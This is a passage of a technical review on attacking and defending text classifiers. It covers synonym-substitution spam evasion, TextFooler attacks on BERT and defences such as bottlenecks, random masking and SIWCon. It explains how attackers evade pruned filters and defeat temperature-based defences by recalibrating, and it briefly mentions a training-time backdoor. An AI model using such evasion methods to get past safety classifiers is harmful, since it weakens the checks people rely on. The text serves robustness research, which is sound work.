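### Pruning creates free synonyms

Contrary to the assumption in the three-filter example, neutralising a word is often almost no burden to the attacker, because another word does the same job. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call this feature cross-substitution. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or "claerance" instead of "clearance", and the message still works.

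Suppose that "money" and "cash" are both signs of spam and a filter gives each a weight of 1. Replacing one with the other leaves the score unchanged. If the designer prunes "cash" from the vocabulary, because it is rarer or adds little once "money" is included, replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by 1. The smaller vocabulary therefore makes it easier for an attacker to evade the filter by using a synonym.

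The same problem occurred in the beer review, where the mask kept "marvellous" but dropped "resplendent". A word-wise mask removes a dropped word from every text, just as a spam filter's designer does when pruning the vocabulary.

Earlier models of evasion penalized the spammer for every word that differed from the original message. Li and Vorobeychik removed the penalty for swapping words within a group of equivalents. They tested how the number of features affects evasion. Their main collection was email from Enron, with 3,172 messages for training and 2,000 for testing in each of five rounds, half of them spam. From a pool of 3,000 words, they kept between 5 and 1,000, choosing those whose frequencies differed most between spam and legitimate mail. They repeated the test on another spam collection and on a set of internet advertisements, using four kinds of classifier, including a neural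 network.

The error rate was typically lowest with a moderate number of features when there was no attacker. An attacker tended to raise the best number, even though using more features increases the risk of fitting chance patterns in the training data. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors. Letting the attacker swap equivalent words without penalty could make errors rise more steeply. A follow-up paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), found that errors rose further as the groups of equivalent words grew.

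The groups in these tests, however, contained words that differed by at most two letters, or by three or four in the follow-up, rather than synonyms. Some of these pairs are plausible misspellings, but others are unrelated words, such as "cat" and "car", that a spammer couldn't swap freely. The tests are therefore better evidence for the general mechanism than for how much synonyms help an attacker.

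One remedy is to replace each group with a single feature that records whether any of its words is present. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. On the Enron emails, this method often beat two others designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on the other spam collection. Grouping also discards differences between words that may help classify ordinary messages. Jones and colleagues later used a similar idea to protect neural classifiers against typos.

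The other remedy treats training as a game. Training sets the filter's weights to minimise the errors that remain after each spammer responds with the smallest change that gets their message through. If that change would exceed a set limit, the spammer sends the original message. This method made fewer errors than the alternatives on all three collections, and in the follow-up it also beat a classifier with a penalty on its largest weight.

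The method's training objective penalised the sum of the weights, which favours short lists of words. But when the simulated spammers could make more queries, the best solutions used more words. The method was slow, and in the follow-up it could handle only dozens of features. A form of adversarial training, which kept adding successful evasions to the training set until it found no new ones, did nearly as well and could handle thousands.

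### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

If a designer has to keep the list of words short, some short lists are safer than others. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, which first appeared in a journal in 2016, start from earlier findings that a spam filter with a smaller dictionary can be just as accurate on ordinary mail and yet need fewer changes to evade. They blame the way designers choose the dictionary, which takes no account of an attacker. Their method picks the set of features θ that maximises

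G(θ) + λ · S(θ)

G is the classifier's accuracy when it is not under attack. S measures how hard evasion is, as the minimum number of words a spammer must change, on average, to get a message through. The weight λ sets how much S counts. In the spam test, the method started with no words and added them one at a time. At each step, it trained a classifier with each remaining candidate word added, simulated attacks on it, and kept the word that gave the best total of G and λ-weighted S.

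They tested it on the same public email collection that Demontis and colleagues used, with a starting vocabulary of 500 words and a linear classifier. The spammer could change up to 20 words. They measured how much spam the filter caught with dictionaries of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words when it wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate mail.

Without an attack, the new method and ordinary selection did not differ significantly. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more spam at all four sizes, even when the spammer had only an imitation of the filter, trained on 500 messages. Ordinary selection had evidently been choosing words that were easy to attack when equally accurate, safer ones were available. But a spammer who knew the words selected by the new method and changed 20 of them could still get through almost every time.

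In a second test, on malicious PDF files, the features were counts of 114 keywords in a file's internal structure. An attacker can easily add keywords but can't remove them without risking damage to the file. The new method was better in most cases, but results varied so much between runs that few of the differences were significant when the attacker had full knowledge. The method mainly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files, which makes sense because an attacker who can only add keywords can't hide the ones already there.

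The same reasoning applies to inserted text. If a spam filter gives weight only to signs of spam and ignores signs of legitimate mail, adding innocent words can't lower its score. This kind of feature selection does improve security, because it removes the features that the attacker can exploit. It works only if attackers always want the same label, as spammers do. With film reviews, an attacker may want to change the label in either direction, so neither kind of evidence is safe to ignore.

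Evenly spread weights alone are not a reliable sign of security. Zhang, Chan and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between how evenly each one spread its weights and how hard it was to evade. They suggest this is partly because the measure of evenness doesn't take the data into account. A filter may have perfectly even weights over 500 words, but if a message contains only two of them, the spammer has only two words to change. Similarly, in the three-filter example, S and E both spread their weights perfectly evenly over the words they use, but one can be evaded with two changes and the other needs ten.

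### A dispute over how to measure effort

In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) say they "empirically disprove" the claim that selecting features weakens security. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten sevens from nines, used a penalty on the sum of the weights to vary the number of pixels the classifiers used, and measured the smallest attack that changed each label.

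Their raw results match the dual-norm account. Selection made the model more vulnerable to a few large changes. Attackers needed about three times as much total change to fool the model with all 784 pixels as to fool one with only 10. But selection helped against small changes spread across the image. Measured by the largest change to any single pixel, the model with 10 pixels withstood about ten times as much as the full model.

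Bao and colleagues argue that comparing total distances is unfair to small models, since the same change is a larger share of a smaller input. After they adjusted each distance for the number of features, the smaller models looked safer against every kind of attack. But the adjusted distance doesn't measure a spammer's effort, since changing three words in an email takes the same work whether the filter's vocabulary has 10 words or 10,000.

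They also found that attacked inputs stood out more from ordinary ones when the model used fewer features, which could help a defender detect attacks. This is a better argument for small models, but the statistic behind it compares whole groups of inputs, so it doesn't show that a filter could pick out a single altered email. The smallest model had this advantage but lost about 4.5% in accuracy.

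Their paper usefully distinguishes the features a designer considers from those that selection later removes. If a filter's designer never included "prof1t", a spammer can use that spelling whether or not the filter later prunes its vocabulary. The filter ignores a synonym because of pruning only if the original vocabulary contained it.

### People trying to evade a filter

Simulated spammers may not behave like real ones. For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people online and paid them to get spam past a filter. In each task, a participant had 20 attempts to rewrite one of ten spam or phishing emails. Participants learned after each attempt whether the filter had blocked the email, and they earned more for staying close to the original. The filter was a simple probabilistic classifier that used 500 words and was about 91% accurate.

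The emails differed in coverage, the share of their words that the filter used as features. Participants scored lower on emails with higher coverage. Every extra ten percentage points of coverage roughly doubled the odds that the filter blocked an attempt, in a statistical model that also accounted for experience and for random errors added to the filter. Ke and colleagues conclude that using fewer features can make evasion easier.

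The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Everyone faced the same 500-word filter, so the experiment never compared a large vocabulary with a small one. Coverage varied only between the ten emails, which must have differed in other ways too, such as length and how obviously they read as spam. With only ten emails to compare, even thousands of attempts can't reliably separate the effect of coverage from the effects of those other differences.

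Ke and colleagues did assign noise at random. When the filter reversed 10% of its decisions, the average score fell from 26.9 to 20.3, mainly because participants found it harder to learn what got through.

The participants' edits also differed from those of most attack programs. Synonyms made up less than 3% of the edits, while changes of one or two characters made up over 45%, though some of those were probably accidental. People also changed far more than they had to, and in many attempts over 40% of the text was new since the previous attempt. The assumption that attackers change as few words as possible fits programs that search for the smallest edit better than it fits people working by trial and error.

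### From linear models to neural networks

A neural network has no fixed weight for each word. The effect of removing "superb" depends on the rest of the review, and a word such as "not" can reverse it. The dual-norm calculation still works approximately for small changes, because the gradient gives each input a temporary weight. But replacing a word is not a small change, and it may change the temporary weights of all the other words. The calculation therefore cannot guarantee how a neural text classifier will respond to a replacement, though it can serve as a guide.

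Some of the experiments suggest that relying on fewer features also makes nonlinear classifiers easier to evade. Li and Vorobeychik's neural network, like their linear classifiers, did best under attack when it used more features. The PDF classifier of Zhang, Chan and colleagues was also nonlinear. However, both classifiers took lists of words or keywords as input, without word order or context.

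In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared linear and neural image classifiers. They made the linear classifiers sparser by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining. This improved accuracy under attacks that could shift every pixel slightly, but the Euclidean distance needed to fool the model stayed the same or shrank slightly. Making neural networks sparser improved both measures, up to a point. The table shows a small network for handwritten digits, trained with a penalty that left more of its internal units at zero.

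| Share of units at zero | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with small shifts to every pixel | Average Euclidean distance needed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |

The sparsest version was the easiest to fool, though its clean accuracy had hardly changed. A designer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness. The same could happen with a selector, because short rationales often reduce accuracy only slightly on long reviews. But Guo and colleagues removed connections and activity inside the network, not parts of the input, and they did not test attacks that change only a few pixels.

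Neural text classifiers could be less vulnerable to this problem than linear spam filters because synonyms usually have similar word vectors. What a network learns about "money" partly carries over to "cash", whereas a linear filter has to learn a separate weight for each. This protection is far from complete, since TextFooler looks for replacements among the nearest vectors and still fools classifiers.

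A contextual selector can also choose new evidence after an attack. If a review contains ten good opinion words and the selector keeps two, it behaves like S on the original text. But if the attacker replaces those two with synonyms that the selector doesn't recognise, the selector may keep two of the other eight, and the predicted label may stay the same. This change in selection violates premise 3 of the security argument, but it helps the defender. A spam filter with a pruned vocabulary can't do this, because the other eight words are no longer among its features. None of these studies tested whether trained selectors recover in this way, and a one-sentence review may contain only one or two opinion words.

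## Defences that compress features, mask at random or even out influence

A selector lets only a few words through to the classifier. Some other defences also restrict what the classifier can use, but they do it by compressing its internal vectors, hiding words at random, or hiding the words that a selector would keep. Another trains the classifier to rely on all words more equally, which is the opposite of selection. All of them have raised accuracy under attack.

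| Approach | What happens to the important words | Assumption | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word selection | The predictor receives only these words | A few words are enough to determine the label | The kept words |
| Feature compression | They enter the network with all the others | Attacks act mainly on features that the label doesn't need | Only unnamed numbers |
| Random masking | Some copies of the text contain them and others don't | Many words carry the evidence | No single set of words |
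| Masking influential words | The model hides them | They may be the attacker's | The hidden words, but not the basis for the label |
| Evening out influence | They lose influence relative to the others | No word should decide the label alone | No short list of decisive words |

### Robust and non-robust features

The case for compression comes from a theory about images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn patterns that do predict the label but that an attacker can easily change. In their theory, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. With a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

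E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose a feature is +1 when a review has more words from a list of praise than from a list of complaints, and −1 otherwise. If it agrees with the label in 80% of reviews, its average in the first test is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can reverse it in 50 of every 80 of those reviews by using synonyms missing from the lists, the average falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the feature is non-robust. With longer lists that include most synonyms, the attacker might reverse it in only 10 of the 80. The average would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the feature would be robust.

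Both versions respond to opinion words, which a good selector keeps. A predictor given the right words may therefore still rely on features of them that aren't robust.

To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a classifier gave them wrong labels, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. The training set looked mislabelled to people, but the new classifier was accurate on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the labels. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier.

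That second result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got only 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. They also found adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one trained network and don't fool otherwise identical networks trained from different random starting points. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases.

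It may also be hard to filter out non-robust features without losing robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose.

### A bottleneck after BERT

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that trained selectors to drop inserted sentences, applied the theory to text in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*. Paranjape and colleagues had used an information bottleneck to choose sentences before the predictor received them, whereas Zhang and colleagues put theirs after BERT, whose output already combines information from every word.

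Their added layer turns BERT's output into a shorter random vector T, with 100 numbers for one-sentence film reviews, and the classification head assigns the label from T. Training minimises

L = L_CE + β · KL(P(T | X) ‖ Q(T))

L_CE is the usual prediction loss. P(T | X) is the distribution of T for a given text X, and Q(T) is a normal distribution that approximates the distribution of T over all texts. The second term penalises information in T about which text it came from.

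For example, suppose that Q has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each number in T. A number with that distribution for every text has no KL penalty. One with a mean of 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a KL penalty of 2.3. With β at 0.1, as in the paper, this adds 0.23 to the loss. Guessing between two labels gives a prediction loss of 0.69, so a number that determines the label lowers the loss by more than its penalty raises it.

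The penalty depends on how much information a feature carries, not on how easily an attacker can change it. Non-robust features are useful by definition, and the loss rewards keeping useful information, so the argument doesn't establish that the bottleneck will remove them. It may still remove many weak features whose penalty outweighs their contribution to prediction.

On SST-2, the collection of one-sentence film reviews, the bottleneck left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.3% compared with 93.2% for plain BERT. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that shifts word vectors.

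| Limit on changed words | Plain BERT | With bottleneck | With bottleneck and FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 40.4% |
| No limit | 5.6% | 21.1% | 23.3% |

Limiting the attacker raised plain BERT's accuracy by 19.7 points, more than the bottleneck did in either row. The bottleneck helped more on longer texts. With the 15% limit, it raised accuracy from 9.1% to 68.6% on news stories and from 0.8% to 52.2% on IMDB reviews. Zhang and colleagues write that their method beat all previously reported defences, but some forms of adversarial training did slightly better against BERT-Attack on both collections.

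A bottleneck that is too narrow makes the model less robust. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of T from 50 to 600 numbers and β from 0 to 6. As they tightened the bottleneck, accuracy under TextFooler rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to losing information about the label. In their plots, the vectors for positive and negative reviews formed separate clusters at β = 1 but lay close together at β = 5, where a small change could move a review across the boundary.

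Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify which words the model used by deleting each one and measuring the change in the label's probability. In one attacked review, the new model relied on "joyless", while plain BERT relied on words such as "perhaps" and "the". Across all attacked reviews, words that matched the review's sentiment contributed more to the correct label in the new model than in plain BERT. But this score, as they note, tends to rise whenever a model gets more labels right, so it isn't separate evidence that the bottleneck found better features. The bottleneck itself doesn't display a rationale. The word-deletion explanation is computed afterwards, by a method that works on any classifier.

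### Keeping the directions of clean text

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compress BERT's output much further. They found that the vectors of clean SST-2 reviews vary mainly along a few directions, and that attacks shift them mainly along a few others. Keeping only the clean directions should therefore remove much of an attack's effect.

Suppose two numbers represent each review, and clean reviews have the form (s, 0), where s is positive for favourable reviews. An attack that moves a favourable review from (2, 0) to (0.5, 3) might fool the original classifier, but the defence keeps only the first number, and 0.5 is still favourable. If the attack moves the review to (−1, 3), the defence gives the wrong label because the first number is now negative. The method protects against shifts away from the clean directions but not along them.

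Zheng and colleagues train one linear layer to compress the vector and another to expand it again, minimising

L = L_adv + L_recon + λ · L_hsic

L_adv is the prediction loss on inputs with adversarially shifted word vectors. L_recon measures how far the expanded vector is from the original, and L_hsic measures the statistical dependence between what the layers keep and what they discard.

Accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler attack rose from 6.1% to 46.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.3%. A second table in the paper gives 43.6% instead of 46.3% for the same model, possibly a misprint. The method worked best with only five to ten dimensions.

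When Zheng and colleagues removed the two layers but kept adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 29.4%. When they kept the layers but removed adversarial training, it was 36.4%. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from the projection. However, accuracy was only 26.5% when they kept the projection and adversarial training but removed the dependence penalty, so on SST-2 the projection helped only in combination with that penalty. The projection also doesn't make the model interpretable, because although a person can inspect ten numbers, nothing links each number to particular words.

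### Voting over random subsets

Random masking does work on words, but without deciding which ones matter. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, introduced Sample Shielding, which needs no change to the classifier:

1. Draw 100 random samples from the text, each containing 30% of its words or sentences.
2. Classify each sample separately.
3. Output the label with the most votes.

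Attackers change few words to preserve the meaning, so most of each sample is unaltered, but few samples avoid the changes completely. If TextFooler has changed 13 words of an average-length IMDB review, a sample of 30% of the words will contain about four of them, and only about one sample in a hundred will contain none. The vote succeeds if four changes are too few to flip a label that took 13 changes to flip. *RobustMask* (2025), which uses random masking to protect systems that rank texts, gives the same explanation.

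The samples also have to include the correct evidence. If only one word reveals a review's sentiment, 70% of the samples will miss it. If ten words each reveal it, 97% of the samples will contain at least one of them. The method therefore suits long texts with repeated evidence. Rusert and Srinivasan did not test it on one-sentence reviews.

They assumed that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical queries, so the attacker has to prepare the text on a private copy of the classifier and submit only the final version. The results below are for BERT on IMDB reviews under TextFooler, with samples of words.

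| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No defence | 1.0% |
| The attacker doesn't know about the sampling | 74.4% |
| The attacker knows, and the website draws new samples | 80% |
| The attacker knows, and the score comes from the attacker's own copy | 18% |

The last two tests used 100 reviews and 30 samples per review. In the first setting, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.8% with the defence.

Knowing about the defence seems to have made the attacker weaker, and the last row suggests that this is because the attack stops too early. It stops as soon as a vote on the private copy gives the wrong label, but many of those wrong votes come from an unlucky set of samples, and the website's new samples give the right label again. When Rusert and Srinivasan repeated the vote 100 times on attacked reviews, accuracy never fell below 75%. They did not try an attacker who keeps changing words until most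 sets of samples give the wrong label, which would be a much harder test.

### A guarantee from chance

Random masking can also provide a guarantee, for a reason similar to the one behind the theorem about word-wise masks. Suppose that a news story has 40 words, and a classifier votes on many copies that each keep four random words and mask the other 36. If an attacker replaces any five words, about 57% of the copies contain none of the replacements. The attack leaves those copies unchanged, so the classifier's votes on them can't change. If the correct label had 95% of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 52% and still wins.

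An attacker can mislead a contextual selector into keeping different words, but can't influence which positions a random mask hides. The guarantee also covers changes to important words, because it limits how many masked copies an attacker can affect, regardless of which words matter.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, guaranteed the labels of more than half of the news stories in their test against any change of five words. On SST-2, they guaranteed more than half of the labels against any change of two words.

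Stronger guarantees require hiding more of the text. When *MaskPure* (2024) tested this method on news stories, masking 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median guarantee against one changed word. Masking 90% raised the median guarantee to five words but lowered accuracy to 91.1%. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to large language models and masks each token independently with a fixed probability.

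These classifiers can label a story from a few words, as a selector's predictor does. But the words differ from copy to copy, so a person would have to read all the copies to see what the vote was based on.

### Hiding the most influential words

RSMI, which Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, introduced, uses the model's own gradients to choose which words to hide:

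1. Add small random numbers to the outputs of three or four of the network's layers.
2. Compute how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in each word's vector. At test time, the correct label is unknown, so the model's prediction takes its place.
3. Hide the two to four words with the strongest reaction.
4. Classify the masked text five times, with different random numbers each time.
5. If the results don't agree clearly enough, make 50 new copies, each hiding a random choice of the highest-ranked words, and combine the predictions on those copies.

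Step 3 does the opposite of word selection. In "A slow start, but the film is funny and the cast is superb," a selector would keep "funny" and "superb". RSMI would probably hide both, leaving "slow" as the clearest opinion word. That could easily leave too little evidence to classify a thirteen-word review, but hiding three words of a 200-word review leaves plenty. Moon and colleagues tested longer reviews, news stories, and questions paired with sentences, but not one-sentence reviews.

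RSMI hides influential words because an attacker may have put them there. The GPS detector looks for alterations among the same kind of words. RSMI doesn't need to detect whether anyone has altered the text, because it also hides the most influential words during training, which forces the classifier to learn to use the words around them.

The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack. The model in the middle column trained with hidden words but received every word at test time.

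| Task and attack | Plain BERT | RSMI without masks at test time | Full RSMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 5.9% | 34.9% | 56.4% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 0.6% | 57.0% | 58.7% |
| News, TextFooler | 16.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| News, PWWS | 34.0% | 75.3% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement came from noise and training. Masking words at test time added 21.5 points in one case and less than three in the others. Clean accuracy rose slightly on IMDB and fell slightly on the news data.

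Moon and colleagues also compared masking influential words with masking random ones, with the noise turned off. When the model masked random words in a single copy, attacks succeeded 65–87% of the time, depending on how many words it masked. When it masked the most influential words instead, they succeeded 81–97% of the time. But attack success against random masking rose to 83–100% when the model averaged its predictions over 50 randomly masked copies. Random masking's advantage with a single copy had come mainly from giving the attacker unreliable feedback, as in the tests of Sample Shielding.

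To avoid the same problem in their main results, they averaged the probabilities over RSMI's copies, because taking a vote would have hidden those probabilities from the attacker. BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews under TextFooler was 20.8 points higher with voting than with averaging.

The noise provides a mathematical guarantee for small shifts in the word vectors, but Moon and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a word may cause a larger shift than the guarantee covers. The full method took about 3.5 times as long as plain classification. It can show which words it masked, which might help a moderator find an alteration but doesn't explain the label.

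### Making words count more equally

RSMI hides the strongest words, which indirectly trains a model to depend on others. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023) train for this directly in *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*. They wanted a model in which no word has much more influence than the rest, so that ranking words by influence would help an attacker less.

Their method, SIWCon, ranks the words in each training text by how strongly the correct label's score reacts to changes in their vectors. The top 40% count as important and the bottom 40% as unimportant. It then makes two damaged copies of the text x: copy a lacks some of the important words, and copy b lacks some of the unimportant ones. Training minimises

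L = L_CE + α · L_con

with

L_con = −log( [s(a, b) + s(x, a) + s(x, b)] / N )

s(u, v) = exp( cos(r(u), r(v)) / τ )

Here r(u) is the network's vector for the whole text u, and s is large when two such vectors point in similar directions. N is the sum of the similarities between x and the other texts in the same training batch, including their damaged copies, plus a constant. α and τ control the strength and sharpness of this loss.

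L_con is low when x, a and b have similar vectors and other texts have different ones. Removing "superb" from a review should therefore change its vector about as little as removing "the". This assumes the damaged copies still mean roughly the same as the original. If the missing word is "not", the loss trains the model to treat opposite statements alike, the fault Jia and Liang call overstability.

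Zhan and colleagues tested three networks on three collections of film reviews. They attacked the networks with TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, and reported averages over five training runs. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack with ordinary training alone and with SIWCon added. MR is another collection of one-sentence reviews.

| Collection | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
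|---|---|---|
| MR | 9.7% → 60.3% | 8.3% → 30.7% |
| SST-2 | 24.7% → 32.0% | 12.3% → 19.3% |
| IMDB | 12.3% → 22.3% | 5.7% → 10.3% |

They report that average accuracy under attack across all three networks rose from 6.85% to 17.45%. More than a quarter of that gain came from one result, BERT on MR with typos. Adding SIWCon to adversarial training raised the average from 33.63% to 40.98%. In both cases, clean accuracy fell by less than one point on average.

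They measured how evenly influence was spread across words by removing the most influential words and then the least influential, and comparing the average drops in the correct label's probability. For BERT on MR, in the TextFooler setting, the gap between the two drops shrank from 0.046 to 0.016, so influence had become more even, as intended.

When Zhan and colleagues removed words at random instead of by rank, SIWCon still raised BERT's accuracy on MR under TextFooler from 8.3% to 22.3%, about 60% of the full gain. Random removal also evened out the words' influence, though less than ranked removal did. Much of SIWCon's effect therefore seems to come from training on incomplete texts, which RSMI's training and random masking also provide.

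### How opposite methods can both help

As the discussion of dual norms showed, selection helps when an attacker rewords or adds weak words, because the classifier ignores them, while evening out influence helps when an attacker can replace only a few strong words. Spam filter E combined the two by ignoring the filler words, as a selector should, and relying evenly on ten useful words, which is the aim of SIWCon.

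Selection alone succeeded most clearly on beer reviews, where the attacker added a sentence and left the original evidence unchanged. SIWCon helped against attacks that replaced or misspelled words. The experiments tested these two kinds of attack separately, so neither result implies that the same method would work against the other kind.

Each method also causes harm if taken too far. Selecting too few words concentrates influence, and evening out influence can give some to irrelevant words. For Zhan and colleagues' recurrent network on IMDB reviews, removing the least influential words lowered the correct label's probability by an average of 0.006 with ordinary training and 0.041 with SIWCon in the DeepWordBug setting. SIWCon had given more influence to words that previously had almost none, which could help an attacker who adds text, though Zhan and colleagues did not test insertion attacks.

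A defence can compress features and still even out the influence of words, because one feature can depend on many words. Filter E reduces a message to a single score, to which ten words contribute equally. *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which presents another defence that works on a network's internal vectors, gives an example from SST-2. Plain BERT relied mostly on the word "hopeless" and failed when TextFooler replaced it. Most of the words contributed to the defended model's prediction, and its label did not change.

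Selecting words and evening out their influence explain only part of the reported improvements. In FLAT, word selection did not help much without the synonym penalty, which is a limited form of evening out, and much of SIWCon's gain came from removing random words.

A model could combine both methods by first selecting all the useful words and then spreading influence evenly among them, but none of these experiments tried this. The model's rationale would be longer than a typical selector's, but a person could still read the ten words that the label depended on.

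## How robustness is measured and what newer tests show

Accuracy under attack depends on the attack and the limits the tester sets, so changing one condition can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose models P and Q both label 100 reviews correctly before a synonym attack. The attack may change up to two words per review and make up to 100 queries. Only P trained on examples from this attack. Every changed label counts as an error. The table uses invented numbers, and each row after the first changes one condition.

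| Test | P | Q | Why the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 70 | 60 | |
| Attack designed around each model's defence | 25 | 45 | P's defence had mostly confused the attack's search |
| Attack that neither model trained on | 50 | 55 | P had learned the habits of the first attack |
| Up to ten words changed | 30 | 40 | P usually relies on three words, so changing two wasn't enough |
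| Up to 5,000 queries | 35 | 50 | P's probabilities barely move, so the search takes longer |
| Only edits that keep the correct label count | 74 | 80 | 4 of P's 30 errors and 20 of Q's 40 came from edits that changed the correct label |

### What the selection studies left untested

A fixed attack alters the text without using the model's outputs. A search-based attack such as TextFooler uses the model's probabilities to choose its changes, but follows the same procedure for every model. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence.

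Chen and colleagues used fixed attacks to compare models on the same altered texts. They accepted any attack that clearly lowered a standard classifier's accuracy. They excluded the gradient-based attacks that they expected to defeat every model. They also excluded edits to the evidence itself, because a selector can only ignore text, and the predictor may misjudge edited evidence even if the selector finds it.

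Zhang and colleagues trained selectors to drop inserted sentences, but tested them only on the kind of attack used in training. Chen and Ji tested FLAT against several attacks not used in its training, but none was designed specifically to defeat it.

The attacks on selectors described earlier don't fill this gap. UAT2E (Zhang, Kong and colleagues) and the synonym tests in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* use edits that leave the label unchanged, and Kong and colleagues' backdoor requires control over training.

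A limited search of the literature found no adaptive attack that edits a text to flip a word-selecting classifier's label, though one may exist. The published accuracy figures for these classifiers come from tests with weaker attacks and may overstate how secure the classifiers are.

### Robustness that is only miscalibration

A search can also fail because the model's probabilities give it too little information. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect on purpose by changing the temperature T in the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities:

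P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

Here l_c is the model's score for label c on text x. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the model gives every text the same label as before. The same adversarial examples therefore still exist, but they become harder to find.

For example, suppose a classifier scores a review 3 for positive and 0 for negative, and deleting "superb" lowers the 3 to 2. At T = 1, the probability of positive falls from 0.953 to 0.881, so TextFooler can detect that the word matters. At T = 0.1, the probability falls by about two billionths, and standard single-precision arithmetic rounds both probabilities to 1.

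Raina and colleagues showed how an attacker can get around this. The attacker picks a temperature that makes the probabilities realistic on some labelled texts, attacks the rescaled model, and submits the resulting texts to the original model. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy, in per cent, on one-sentence film reviews.

| Model | No attack | TextFooler | TextFooler after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
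| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 17.8 | – |
| Same model, low temperature | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| A recent form of adversarial training | 87.9 | 56.5 | 18.4 |

The last row shows that the illusion can arise by accident. A gradient-rescaling step in that training method had made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. Recalibrating the model removed almost all of its apparent advantage.

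Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating models in every robustness test. The gains that FLAT, SIWCon and the information bottleneck after BERT showed under TextFooler need this check, but Chen and colleagues' results don't, because their fixed sentences never depended on the models' probabilities. Raina and colleagues list contrastive learning, which SIWCon is based on, among the approaches they had not examined.

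Training at a high temperature also produced a smaller gain in robustness that remained after recalibration. It pushes the scores for different labels further apart, which makes the predicted label harder to flip. Training at T = 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, even after recalibration, and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

### The 2025 defence benchmark

High-temperature training did far better in a larger comparison, Wang and Lin's *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025). They tested eight defences, none of which selects words, against TextFooler on six datasets and TextBugger on four of them. Three of the defences shift word vectors during training, two train the model towards less certain labels, and one stops the training loss from falling too low. The other two are high-temperature training, which they call TTSO, and their own variant, TTSO++.

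TTSO++ had the highest accuracy under attack in every comparison, and TTSO usually came second. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler.

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
| Best of the three that shift word vectors | 10.7% |
| Better of the two that soften labels | 15.5% |
| TTSO | 41.6% |
| TTSO++ | 43.3% |

Both methods added only about 10% to RoBERTa's training time on SST-2, while the slowest defence made training take more than six times as long. The gains in accuracy under attack were smaller on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where TTSO++ raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.0%.

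Wang and Lin discuss the illusion of robustness and attribute the two methods' success to correcting miscalibration. However, in the main paper they don't mention recalibrating the models before attacking them. This matters because high-temperature training can itself cause overconfidence. A model trained at T = 10 learns to spread its scores widely, so its probabilities become extreme if it then runs at T = 1.

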